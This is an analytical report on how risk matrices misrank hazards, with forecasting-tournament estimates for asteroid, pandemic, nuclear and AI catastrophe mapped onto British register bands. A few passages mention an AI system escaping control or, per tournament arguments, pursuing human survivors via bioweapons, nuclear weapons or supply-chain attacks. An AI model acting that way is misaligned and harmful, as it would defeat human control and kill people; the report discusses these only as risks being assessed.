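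A risk matrix can still put hazards in the wrong order when its bands are logarithmic and its scores are added, because each cell covers a 25-fold range of expected loss and the ranges of neighbouring totals overlap. On the British bands, a 24% chance of 990 deaths scores 8 (4 for likelihood plus 4 for impact), and a 26% chance of 210 deaths scores 9 (5 plus 4). The first hazard ranks lower, although its expected toll is about 238 deaths and the second's is about 55.

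A bigger problem is the open-ended bands on grids like the British one. The cell where the lowest likelihood band meets the top severity band could contain a one-in-a-billion chance of 1,001 deaths (an expected toll of about a millionth of a death) or a 0.1% chance of 69 million deaths (an expected toll of 69,000). The cell can't be red because the first risk is too small, and it can't be green because the second is too large, given that the expected toll in even the worst cell on the grid starts at only about 250. It therefore has to be yellow, which gives the reader almost no information about the size of the risk.

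If the top severity band has no upper limit, a risk matrix can fail to rank the worse hazard higher, however its cells are coloured. Suppose one hazard has a 2% chance of causing 2,000 deaths and another has a 0.1% chance of causing 2 million. Both are in the top severity band, and the first has the higher likelihood score, so any sensible colour scheme must rate it at least as high as the second. But the expected death toll is 40 for the first and 2,000 for the second. The only solution is to add severity bands until the two hazards fall in different ones.

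Aviation has a similar problem at a much smaller scale. Wolters Kluwer describes an example severity table from the International Civil Aviation Organization in which an accident with one or two deaths has to go in the same category as one with mass casualties.

Open-ended likelihood bands cause the opposite error. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, and the weekly leak would rank higher because each spill is worse. But the more frequent leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

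### Worse than a coin toss

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing. Take a two-by-two grid that splits both axes at 0.5. A hazard is high if both its likelihood and severity are above 0.5, low if both are below, and medium otherwise. Now suppose that the more severe a hazard is, the less likely it is, according to this rule:

likelihood = 0.75 − severity

| Severity | Likelihood | Product | Rating |
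|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

The product of likelihood and severity is largest in the middle of the line, where the two are equal, and shrinks towards both ends. Both are also below 0.5 in the middle, so the matrix rates those hazards low. Every hazard rated low has a product of at least 0.125, every hazard rated medium has a smaller product, and no hazard is rated high. The matrix therefore puts any two hazards with different ratings in the wrong order.

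If the hazards are spread evenly along the line, a third are rated low and two thirds medium. Two hazards picked at random have different ratings in 4 cases out of 9, and the matrix ranks them wrongly every time. In the other 5 cases the ratings tie, so the user has to guess and is right half the time. Someone relying on the matrix would therefore be right in about 28% of comparisons, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

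Cox's warning applies when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, as they usually are for catastrophes, since the worst tend to be the rarest. Small earthquakes, for instance, far outnumber large ones. Vatanpour and colleagues add that risk managers work hardest on the most serious hazards, which makes them rarer still.

The resemblance is only partial. In Cox's example, the matrix *overrates* the rare disaster at the bottom of the table, whose product of likelihood and severity is about a quarter of the largest, so the example doesn't show that matrices underrate catastrophes. For real hazards, the direction of the error depends on how quickly likelihood falls as severity rises. If hazards that are 100 times worse are only ten times rarer, the worst have the largest expected losses, and a grid that rates them low is wrong. A low rating is right if they are 1,000 times rarer,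 because the worst then have the smallest expected losses.

A better grid also corrects the order in this example. On the four-by-four grid with Cox's colours, the hazards in the middle of the line are yellow and those at both ends are green.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether a risk matrix would misorder real hazards, using data on 12 infections that donated blood can transmit in Canada. They ranged from Epstein-Barr virus, present in 90% of donors, to HIV, present in one in a million. The team scored each infection's severity from 10 to 100,000 points and found that severity had a strong negative correlation with frequency (−0.81, where −1 is the strongest possible). Despite this correlation, the matrix put the low-risk and medium-risk infections in the right order.

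The team produced a reversal only by generating four more hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these rated medium with risk values of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real infection called TT virus rated low with a value of 3. Cox's warning is mathematically sound, but this test gives little indication of how often reversals occur in practice. The researchers also assigned the severity points using their own judgement, and different points would have produced different risk values.

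### How many pairs can a matrix compare?

According to Cox, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The three-by-three grid shows why the share is so small. A reader who sees only the colours can be sure of the order only when one hazard is red and the other green, because the products in yellow cells overlap with those in both red and green cells. If hazards are scattered evenly over the grid, five ninths are green and one ninth are red, so the chance that a random pair contains one of each is 2 × 5/9 × 1/9, or about 12%.

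The matrix can still be right about some of the other 88%, since many yellow hazards are larger than the green ones beside them, but the colours alone don't show which. The percentage also assumes that hazards are evenly scattered, and real hazards rarely are.

A matrix cannot separate many pairs of hazards because of range compression, which means that very different risks get the same rating. Among the blood infections, the low rating covered risk values from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. More bands would narrow the range in each cell, but assessors would then need better evidence to choose between them. Likelihood estimates for a hazard such as AI catastrophe differ by large factors, so narrow bands might simply shift the disagreement from the size of the risk to the choice of cell.

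A matrix can't combine risks either. Suppose AI has a 0.8% chance of causing some disaster within five years, which falls in the 0.2% to 1% band on the British scale. If officials split the disaster into five separate routes with a 0.16% chance each, every route falls in the lowest band, and nobody can recover the original rating by adding the five together. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard that acknowledges that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one.

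*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* includes among its 24 problems a related test, that the combined score for two risks should never exceed the sum of their separate scores. Likelihood times severity passes this test, but the test can't be applied to colours because they can't be added. The paper also questions why some engineering methods lower a hazard's score when it is easy to detect, since detection alone doesn't make the hazard less severe.

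### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Cox's examples are deliberately simple. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined whether matrices in actual use have the same flaws. They searched a petroleum engineering database and found 527 papers that mentioned risk matrices. They kept papers published since 2000 that both recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one, then removed repeated examples. This left 30 papers, on subjects from drilling to pipeline inspection.

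All 30 matrices broke at least one of Cox's rules, and eight could rate a rare catastrophe below hazards with smaller expected losses. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a 5% chance of losing $250 million, which has an expected loss of $12.5 million and is yellow on their grid. The red risks they compare it with have expected losses of at most $11.25 million (a 45% chance of losing $25 million), but a company that followed the colours would deal with all of them before the catastrophe.

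They also found that rankings could depend on an arbitrary choice of numbering. Some companies give the worst band the highest score, while others give it a score of 1. Five of the 30 papers used the second method. The table applies both methods to three things that can go wrong while drilling a well, multiplying the likelihood score by the severity score. The expected losses use the study's midpoints of $3 million, $12.5 million and $50 million.

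| Outcome | Chance | Loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1m to $5m | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) | $1.2m |
| Trouble controlling the well | 10% | $5m to $20m | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) | $1.25m |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20m | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) | $2.5m |

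The blowout goes from last to first, although nothing about the well has changed. The order changes because the scores are multiplied. Adding them would give the same order under both methods, because reversing the six-point scales replaces each total with 14 minus that total. But the order would still be wrong. The loss of drilling fluid would come first with 9, and the other two would tie with 8, although the blowout has the largest expected loss.

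The boundaries between bands can also change the ranking. Thomas and colleagues made each severity band a fixed multiple of the one below, then varied the multiple. With 1 as the worst score, the blowout ranked last when the multiple was 3.0, second when it was 3.2 and first when it was 3.4. These changes moved the start of the top band from $8.1 million to about $10.5 million and then $13.4 million. Few people could justify choosing one of these boundaries over another, but the choice determines which danger the company tackles first.

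Thomas and colleagues also calculated a "lie factor", which divides the proportional rise in the real quantity by the proportional rise in the score. On the drilling grid, moving from severity 3 to severity 4 raises the typical loss by 380%, from $625,000 to $3 million, but raises the score by only 33%, so the lie factor is 11.4. Among the nine papers that gave enough figures, the highest average lie factors were 745 for severity and 5,935 for probability. These figures exclude the top severity band, which had no upper limit and would have made the factor infinite. However, any logarithmic scale numbered 1, 2, 3 would have a high lie factor, and that does no harm to readers who understand that the numbers are only labels.

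People tend to avoid extreme scores, which can narrow the range of scores further. In the six papers with enough data, 83% of the likelihood scores and 52% of the severity scores were in the middle of the scale. An even spread on a five-band scale would put 60% in the middle three bands, so only the likelihood figure suggests avoidance. An assessor with this habit would give a rare catastrophe too high a likelihood score, which would partly offset the other errors.

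The study shows that the industry's matrices could mislead, but not how often they led a company to a worse decision. There is also some evidence of the opposite error. *Pitfalls of Using the Wrong Risk Matrix in PHA and LOPA*, a paper by engineers about two methods for analysing hazards at industrial plants, reports that corporate matrices could be too strict about severe but unlikely accidents and require unwarranted safeguards.

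Whether such a rating is too strict depends partly on what people want to avoid. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that risk can't be measured until the decision-maker has said how bad each outcome would be to them. He reproduces a US Army grid that gives severity a weight of 0.6 and likelihood a weight of 0.4 without explaining why. A hazard rated "almost never" and "catastrophic" scores 2.8 on this grid, slightly more than the 2.6 for one rated "almost certain" and "negligible". Someone who wants above all to avoid ruin might think that gap far too small, and someone who cares only about expected loss might want the order reversed.

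### The case for keeping matrices

Cox advised organisations to use matrices with caution and to explain the judgements built into them, but he did not call for abolishing matrices. Vatanpour and colleagues similarly thought that building a matrix could start a useful discussion about what might go wrong, as long as the result only informs the decision.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a matrix brings the main risks to the attention of senior managers without swamping them with detail on lesser ones. This helps in an organisation with hundreds of risks, most of which will never need a detailed study.

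The security consultant Julian Talbot makes the fullest defence of risk matrices in *What's right with risk matrices?* (2017). He accepts Cox's criticisms but argues that most of the flaws matter only when people use a matrix on its own. Matrices are meant to give a rough order of priority, he says, so whether a risk comes third or fourth is unlikely to matter. He also compares criticising a badly defined matrix, without considering the information that goes into it, to testing a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory. He doesn't dispute the result, but he questions whether it reflects how people use matrices.

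This is largely convincing for ordinary workplace risks. Talbot describes a leaking pipe in an office kitchen that might make someone slip. The leak gets a low rating on the matrix, but a plumber costs little, so a sensible manager has it fixed anyway. The rating does no harm because the manager also considers the cost, which Cox said anyone allocating resources must do.

The defence is weaker for catastrophes. Swapping the third and fourth items on a list is a small error if both get attention, but a catastrophe in the lowest likelihood band may get none. Managers can correct a wrong rating for a wet floor because they can see the floor, but they have no comparable experience of an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes control. Talbot also tells assessors to consider the worst *credible* outcome rather than the worst case. That is sound advice for a slippery floor, but for AI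 it has the same drawback as the British register's reasonable worst case.

Talbot adds the scores for likelihood and consequence, and says that multiplying them would give the same practical results. This is wrong, and the error directly affects where rare catastrophes rank. Adding the scores puts a hazard that scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for consequence above one that scores 2 and 3, but multiplying them puts it below.

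Talbot's advice on defining risks, however, would improve any ranking that includes AI. He wants each entry to state the consequence, what is at risk, the source of the danger and the event. He says that "climate change" is not a single risk and can't be rated as one. The same is true of "AI catastrophe". Assessors could at least try to place a more specific event on a grid, such as a terrorist group using an AI model to make a virus that kills a million people.

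### Do matrices lead to better decisions?

Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions about risk. When Bratvold presented the work at a conference in 2013, some practitioners replied that matrices were good communication tools whatever their flaws, according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. Bratvold answered that using them meant "having the wrong conversation".

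Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested the claim about communication in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*. Their two experiments with 2,699 members of the British public used hypothetical flood risks and the National Risk Register's likelihood bands. In the first, participants saw either a short text or one of three matrices, then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two had fallen more. People with a standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers and those with text 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Only a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right did clearly better than text, and its average was only 7.75.

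In the second experiment, half of the participants saw axes with bands labelled 1 to 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, to show that each band was five times the one before. The first group averaged 7.6 correct answers and the second averaged 10.4. Part of the difference came from questions whose answers could be read straight off the new labels, but a clear improvement remained when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out.

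Many people had evidently treated a score of 5 as only slightly more than a score of 4, the misunderstanding that the lie factor measures. Better labels reduce it with little effort, but they can't help when the top band has no upper limit.

These experiments tested understanding and hypothetical choices, so they don't show whether a government or company with a matrix prepares better than one without. Weather services can test this more easily because storms are frequent enough to compare warnings with what happened. Even there, *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) found that such warnings could have perverse outcomes and lacked an objective method of evaluation. Taggart and Wilke propose basing the warnings on forecasts that give a probability for each level of severity. Forecasters can check those probabilities against later events, which isn't possible for extinction.

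## Where do numerical estimates put the four hazards?

Checking whether a risk matrix misplaces real hazards requires a numerical estimate of how likely each one is. The evidence for these estimates is uneven. Estimates for asteroids can draw on craters, and those for pandemics on death records. For nuclear war, the evidence is limited to two bombed cities and a list of false alarms. No AI catastrophe has happened, so every figure for it is someone's judgement.

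### Asteroids and pandemics

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) uses craters and telescope observations to estimate how often objects of three sizes hit Earth. The last column converts these intervals to the British register's five-year period.

| Diameter | Area devastated | Average interval | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | A city | 100 years | 4.9% |
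| 300 m | A country | 100,000 years | 0.005% |
| 3 km | The world | 10 million years | 0.00005% |

A one-kilometre asteroid falls between the last two rows. Between 300 metres and 3 kilometres, the diameter grows tenfold and the interval between impacts grows a hundredfold, so the interval grows with the square of the diameter. A one-kilometre asteroid is about 3.3 times as wide as a 300-metre one, so its interval is about 11 times as long, or 1.1 million years. Another common figure is one impact in 500,000 years. The chance of an impact in five years is 0.0005% on the first figure and 0.001% on the second.

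Sky surveys can lower the estimated near-term risk below these long-run averages. If astronomers have tracked 90% of the asteroids in a size class and none is on course to hit the Earth, the danger for the next few decades comes from the other 10%, so the chance of an impact is a tenth of the long-run average.

Pandemics have a long historical record, but it is harder to interpret. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes how participants used that record in the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament that supplied the Lancet Commission's figures for AI. They estimated the chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. Most teams thought history implied a yearly chance of 0.3% to 0.35%, though estimates ranged from 0.1% to 0.5%. The teams disagreed about how many centuries to include and how far to trust old death tolls.

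If the historical rate continues, the chance of such a disaster by 2100 is about 20% to 24%. The superforecasters' median was only 3.63%, and the biological risk experts' median was 8.14%. Most participants thought that vaccines, antibiotics and better general health had made such a disaster less likely, despite more travel and older populations. One team added that many of the worst epidemics happened when an existing disease reached people with no immunity to it, as smallpox did in the Americas. Now that the world is so connected, a disaster on that scale would probably require a new pathogen. These reasons are sensible, but the sixfold cut from the historical rate to the superforecasters' figure is based on judgement rather than data.

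Engineered pathogens have hardly any record to adjust. The superforecasters put the chance that one would kill more than 1% of humanity at 4%, and the experts put it at 10.25%.

### Nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which could mean that the risk is low or that the world has been lucky. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* explains how participants in the same tournament dealt with this. Most put the historical rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, because the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted any hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two events in 77 years.

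The absence of a nuclear catastrophe since 1945 doesn't rule out a high probability of one by 2100. Some participants used the "rule of three", which says that if something hasn't happened in n years, its yearly chance could still be as high as about 3/n. At that rate, there would be a 5% chance of going n years without it. For 77 years, the upper limit is 3/77, or about 3.9% a year, which would make a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 about 95% likely.

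Another method is to count near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and estimate how likely each was to end in war. If there were ten in 77 years and each had a 1% chance of causing a war, the yearly risk is about 0.13%. With a 10% chance each, it is about 1.3%. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the chance of war would be about 10% in the first case and 64% in the second. One team admitted that such adjustments were "very subjective". Some near misses may also still be classified. Willis and colleagues found that published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80%.

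The death toll of a nuclear war is also uncertain. The biggest unknown is nuclear winter, the cooling caused by smoke from burning cities. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made their own forecasts, then exchanged arguments and wrote up their reasons in teams. Forecasts about dates as distant as 2100 could not be checked in time to reward accuracy, so for these the institute rewarded participants who best predicted the others' answers. It also paid people for persuading others, but few changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential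 Risks"*.

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the median chance of each by 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
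| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.0043% | – |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The experts in each of the first four rows are specialists in that hazard. About 30 answered the questions on AI, and 13 answered the questions on nuclear weapons. The organisers feared that open discussion of deadly pathogens might give someone dangerous ideas, so they asked about pathogens in a separate survey after the tournament, which only seven biological experts completed. A median of seven answers can change a lot if one or two people revise theirs.

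Whether AI or nuclear war is the bigger danger depends on how many deaths are being considered. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely to kill everyone. Both judgements make sense if a nuclear war would leave survivors in remote places and an AI system that had turned against people might pursue those survivors.

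Experts and superforecasters disagreed least about the hazards that have some historical record. They gave nearly the same chance of a catastrophe from natural pathogens, and the experts' estimate for nuclear catastrophe was only twice the superforecasters'. The experts' estimate was about eight times as high for extinction from AI and 100 times as high for extinction from an engineered pathogen.

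For AI, the teams had only arguments, and Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists the main ones. Sceptics doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and pointed out that millions of people live in remote places where killing them would be difficult and of little use to an AI system. Those more worried mentioned bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

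People who gave a high figure for one hazard tended to give high figures for the others, so the order of the hazards is more stable than the percentages. If a pessimist doubles every estimate, the order stays the same, but several hazards may move into a higher likelihood band.

However, the order of the hazards varies somewhat between estimates. Hadshar also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimates for an "existential catastrophe" within a century, meaning extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. Ord gave 10% for AI, 3.3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. Ord, the superforecasters and the experts all put AI first among the threats to humanity's survival. The superforecasters put nuclear war second, while Ord and the experts put engineered pathogens second.

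Participants' funding choices didn't simply follow the size of the risks. Asked to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave the largest share to AI. But when the superforecasters were asked in the survey after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes, they gave the most to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests they thought AI was underfunded at the time, even though it deserved less in total than nuclear risk.

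### Newer estimates

These estimates date from 2022, and those for AI are the most outdated. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. This matters because the low figures for AI depended partly on doubts that powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, but 1% if AI that could fully replace human labour existed by 2070. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6% under the same condition.

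The most prominent new figure is Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger publicly supported Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Comparing Hubinger's estimate with the experts' median of 3% by 2100 doesn't show how far the field as a whole has moved, because his is one person's view.

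A larger and more recent survey covers nuclear war. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, or about 0.26% and 0.05% a year. A sample of the American public said 10%.

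The threshold of 10 million deaths is about one-eightieth of the tournament's, so the chance of reaching it ought to be higher. The experts gave about twice the yearly rate that the tournament's experts did, but the superforecasters gave a rate no higher than the tournament's superforecasters. The two groups of superforecasters may have included different people, or opinion may have shifted, but the comparison suggests that even skilled forecasters don't always adjust much for the size of the event.

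Earlier surveys asked about nuclear events of different sizes. In 2005, 79 security experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%, or about 2.2% a year. No attack occurred, but that is only weak evidence against their estimate. In 2015, the median estimate among 50 experts was a 5% chance of a nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years, or about 0.2% a year.

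The UKHSA's 2026 pandemic estimate is newer still, but it doesn't update the tournament's figures, because hardly any of the pandemics it covers would kill a tenth of humanity.

### Expected deaths and the British bands

The tournament asked about the same two thresholds for every hazard, which makes a rough calculation of expected deaths possible. Let N be the world's population. Every extinction is also a catastrophe, so the chance of a catastrophe times 10% of N counts the first tenth of the deaths, and the chance of extinction times the other 90% of N adds the rest:

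expected deaths ≥ P(catastrophe) × 0.1N + P(extinction) × 0.9N

The result is a minimum because a catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth of humanity without killing everyone. It is also rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

Take the superforecasters' figures for AI. At a constant yearly chance from 2022 to 2100, 2.13% becomes 0.138% in any five years, and 0.38% becomes 0.0244%. With a population of eight billion:

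- first tenth: 0.00138 × 0.8 billion = 1.1 million
- the rest: 0.000244 × 7.2 billion = 1.8 million
- total: 2.9 million expected deaths in five years

The table repeats this for nuclear weapons and for pathogens, with natural and engineered pathogens combined. The last row covers a one-kilometre asteroid, which is expected to hit once in 500,000 years and assumed to kill a tenth of humanity. The scores are those of the British register. They all use a five-year period, although officials would use two years for a deliberate attack.

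| Hazard | Superforecasters: chance of catastrophe | Likelihood score | Expected deaths | Experts: chance of catastrophe | Likelihood score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.14% | 1 | 2.9 million | 0.82% | 2 | 20.6 million |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.26% | 2 | 2.4 million | 0.53% | 2 | 6.8 million |
| Pathogens | 0.12% | 1 | 1.0 million | 0.25% | 2 | 6.7 million |
| 1 km asteroid | 0.001% | 1 | 8,000 | 0.001% | 1 | 8,000 |

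All four hazards would get the top severity score, since each would kill well over 1,000 people in Britain, so their order on the grid depends only on likelihood. On the superforecasters' figures, nuclear war comes first and the other three tie. On the experts' figures, AI, nuclear war and pathogens tie for first and asteroids come last. Both sets of figures give the same order by expected deaths, with AI first, then nuclear war, pathogens and asteroids, although the experts' figures for nuclear war and pathogens are almost equal.

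If officials scored only extinction, AI would score 1 on both sets of figures, the same as the asteroid, but 4 on Hubinger's estimate. His estimate of just over 5% in five years implies about 410 million expected deaths, more than 140 times the superforecasters' total for AI.

### Which errors survive when the inputs change

With the superforecasters' figures, the matrix ranks nuclear war above AI, although AI has the higher expected toll. This rank reversal depends on the assumption that a catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of humanity. If such catastrophes kill more than about 14% on average, whatever their cause, nuclear war has the higher expected toll and the matrix ranks the two correctly. Willis and colleagues think that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, so the share could easily exceed 14%. With the experts'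 figures, AI has the higher expected toll whatever share is assumed, but the matrix ranks the two equally.

On the superforecasters' figures, the tie between AI and the asteroid is a much clearer error. Both hazards score 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, but the expected death toll from AI is about 360 times as high. Even if the superforecasters overestimated both chances for AI a hundredfold, its expected toll would still be more than three times the asteroid's. Only an extreme estimate reverses the order. Hadshar lists one by Fodor, who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2120 at 0.0005%, or roughly 2,000 expected deaths in five years. That figure leaves out AI disasters that don't kill everyone.

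Pathogens are harder to place because so much of their toll comes from smaller events. The calculation ignores any pandemic that kills less than a tenth of humanity. Including those that kill more than 1% raises the superforecasters' total for pathogens up to 2100 from about 15 million to 20 million. Replacing their forecast for natural pandemics with the higher historical rate raises it further, to about 35 million, close to the 37 million for nuclear war. The ranking of pathogens and nuclear war therefore depends on how much protection modern medicine gives.

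Another error comes from the top severity band, which has no upper limit. The UK government's 2026 matrix puts the loss of drinking water in the same square as a pandemic that makes half the population ill. Extinction would be in the same severity band as both.

The worst square on the British grid starts at a 25% chance of 1,001 deaths, or about 250 expected deaths in Britain. An event that killed all 69 million people in the country would produce the same expected deaths at a chance of one in 276,000. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction from AI, averaged over the century, is 0.0244%, which is 67 times that chance and gives nearly 17,000 expected deaths in Britain. The matrix would still put it four likelihood bands below a hazard that only just reached the worst square. Even if the AI estimate were fifty times lower, it would still give more expected deaths than that hazard.

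If a one-kilometre asteroid killed a tenth of the British population, the expected toll would be 0.001% of 6.9 million, or 69 deaths. That is below 250, so the matrix is right to put the asteroid lower. A rating that is badly wrong for one rare catastrophe can therefore be reasonable for another.

Few hazards in or near the worst square would kill as few as 1,001 people, so comparing AI with the register's actual pandemic scenario is fairer. In that scenario, 34.5 million people could fall ill. If we assume, for illustration, that 1% of them would die, that is about 345,000 deaths. Multiplying by the register's likelihood of 5% to 25% gives roughly 17,000 to 86,000 expected deaths.

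If Britain suffered in proportion to the rest of the world, the expected British toll from AI would be about 25,000 using the superforecasters' figures, which is within the range for the pandemic, and about 178,000 using the experts', which is well above it. So if officials added AI to the grid below the pandemic, they would be clearly wrong by the experts' figures but could well be right by the superforecasters'.

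### A chance that rises over time

The forecasters did not expect the risk from AI to be spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, as all these conversions assume. They also gave figures for 2030 and 2050, which can be used to calculate the average yearly chance in each period. For example, the experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.35% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. If it hasn't happened by 2030, the chance that it happens by 2050 is 1 − 0.95/0.9965, or about 4.7%. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 0.24% a year over those 20 years.

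| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Late 2022 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI, experts | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

The yearly chance of nuclear catastrophe changes little, so the constant-chance formula suits it fairly well. The chance may be steady partly because nobody knows when the next crisis will come. The median expert in the 2024 survey thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe and that war between Russia and NATO would triple it. They gave the invasion a 25% chance by 2030.

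The yearly chance of an AI catastrophe rises almost thirtyfold after 2030 on the superforecasters' figures and more than fivefold on the experts' figures. Both groups thought nuclear catastrophe more likely than AI catastrophe up to 2030, but the experts thought AI catastrophe more likely over the following 20 years. If the experts were right, a register published in 2022 should have ranked nuclear war above AI, and one published in 2031 should rank AI higher.

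Spread evenly over time, the experts' 3% for extinction from AI comes to 0.195% in any five years, just inside the lowest British band. But their other figures imply that the chance changes over time. Their figure for 2030 was only 0.02%, or about 0.013% in five years, which is 15 times lower than the even spread gives. For the two decades after 2030, their figures imply about 0.27% in five years, which belongs in the second band.

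The rise also weakens the case that the British grid underrates AI now. Using the superforecasters' figures up to 2030, the expected toll from AI over five years is about 55,000 deaths worldwide, compared with 2.9 million when the risk is spread evenly. The lower figure is still about seven times the asteroid's toll. In Britain it comes to about 470 deaths, which is less than twice the 250-death threshold for the worst square and far below the toll from the pandemic scenario. However, both groups expected slower progress in AI than has occurred, so the dangerous period they expected after 2030 may come sooner.

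Hubinger also expects the risk to grow. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), he called the risk from current models "low" but worried that AI might soon develop and improve itself to a dangerous point. A 10% chance over the decade might then mean, for instance, 2% in the first five years and 8.2% in the next five. Officials using those figures would score the likelihood of extinction from AI as 3 in 2026 and 4 in 2031. If they assumed a constant chance, they would score it 4 from the start.

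The later score may matter more for planning than the current one, because institutions and safeguards take years to build. A register that covers only the next five years would not show the higher score until the more dangerous period had begun.

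## How far can a probability for AI catastrophe be trusted?

In September 2026, millions of people saw estimates of the chance of human extinction and learned that leading AI researchers routinely put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more, Axios reported. These percentages, like the tournament's medians, can change greatly depending on the question asked.

### A percentage or "one in X"

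Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. When it asked for percentages, the median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both fell between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'.

The institute then asked the same group again in a different format. It listed ten events with known chances, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimates fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

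The estimated chance of extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. With a population of eight billion, that reduces expected deaths from 160 million to about 270. Both estimates would fall in the British register's lowest likelihood band, since 2% by 2100 is about 0.13% in five years.

The second survey changed both the answer format and the examples beside it, so it can't show how much each contributed. Some people may also have taken the list as a hint that their first answers were too high. Ezra Karger, a research director at the institute, describes a further test in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest chance still on it. They may have meant only that extinction from AI was as unlikely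 as anything on the list, so 1 in 30 million is poor evidence of what they believed.

The original 2% may be no better. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%. Someone who thinks in percentages may consider 15% low, but few people would board a plane with a 15% chance of crashing.

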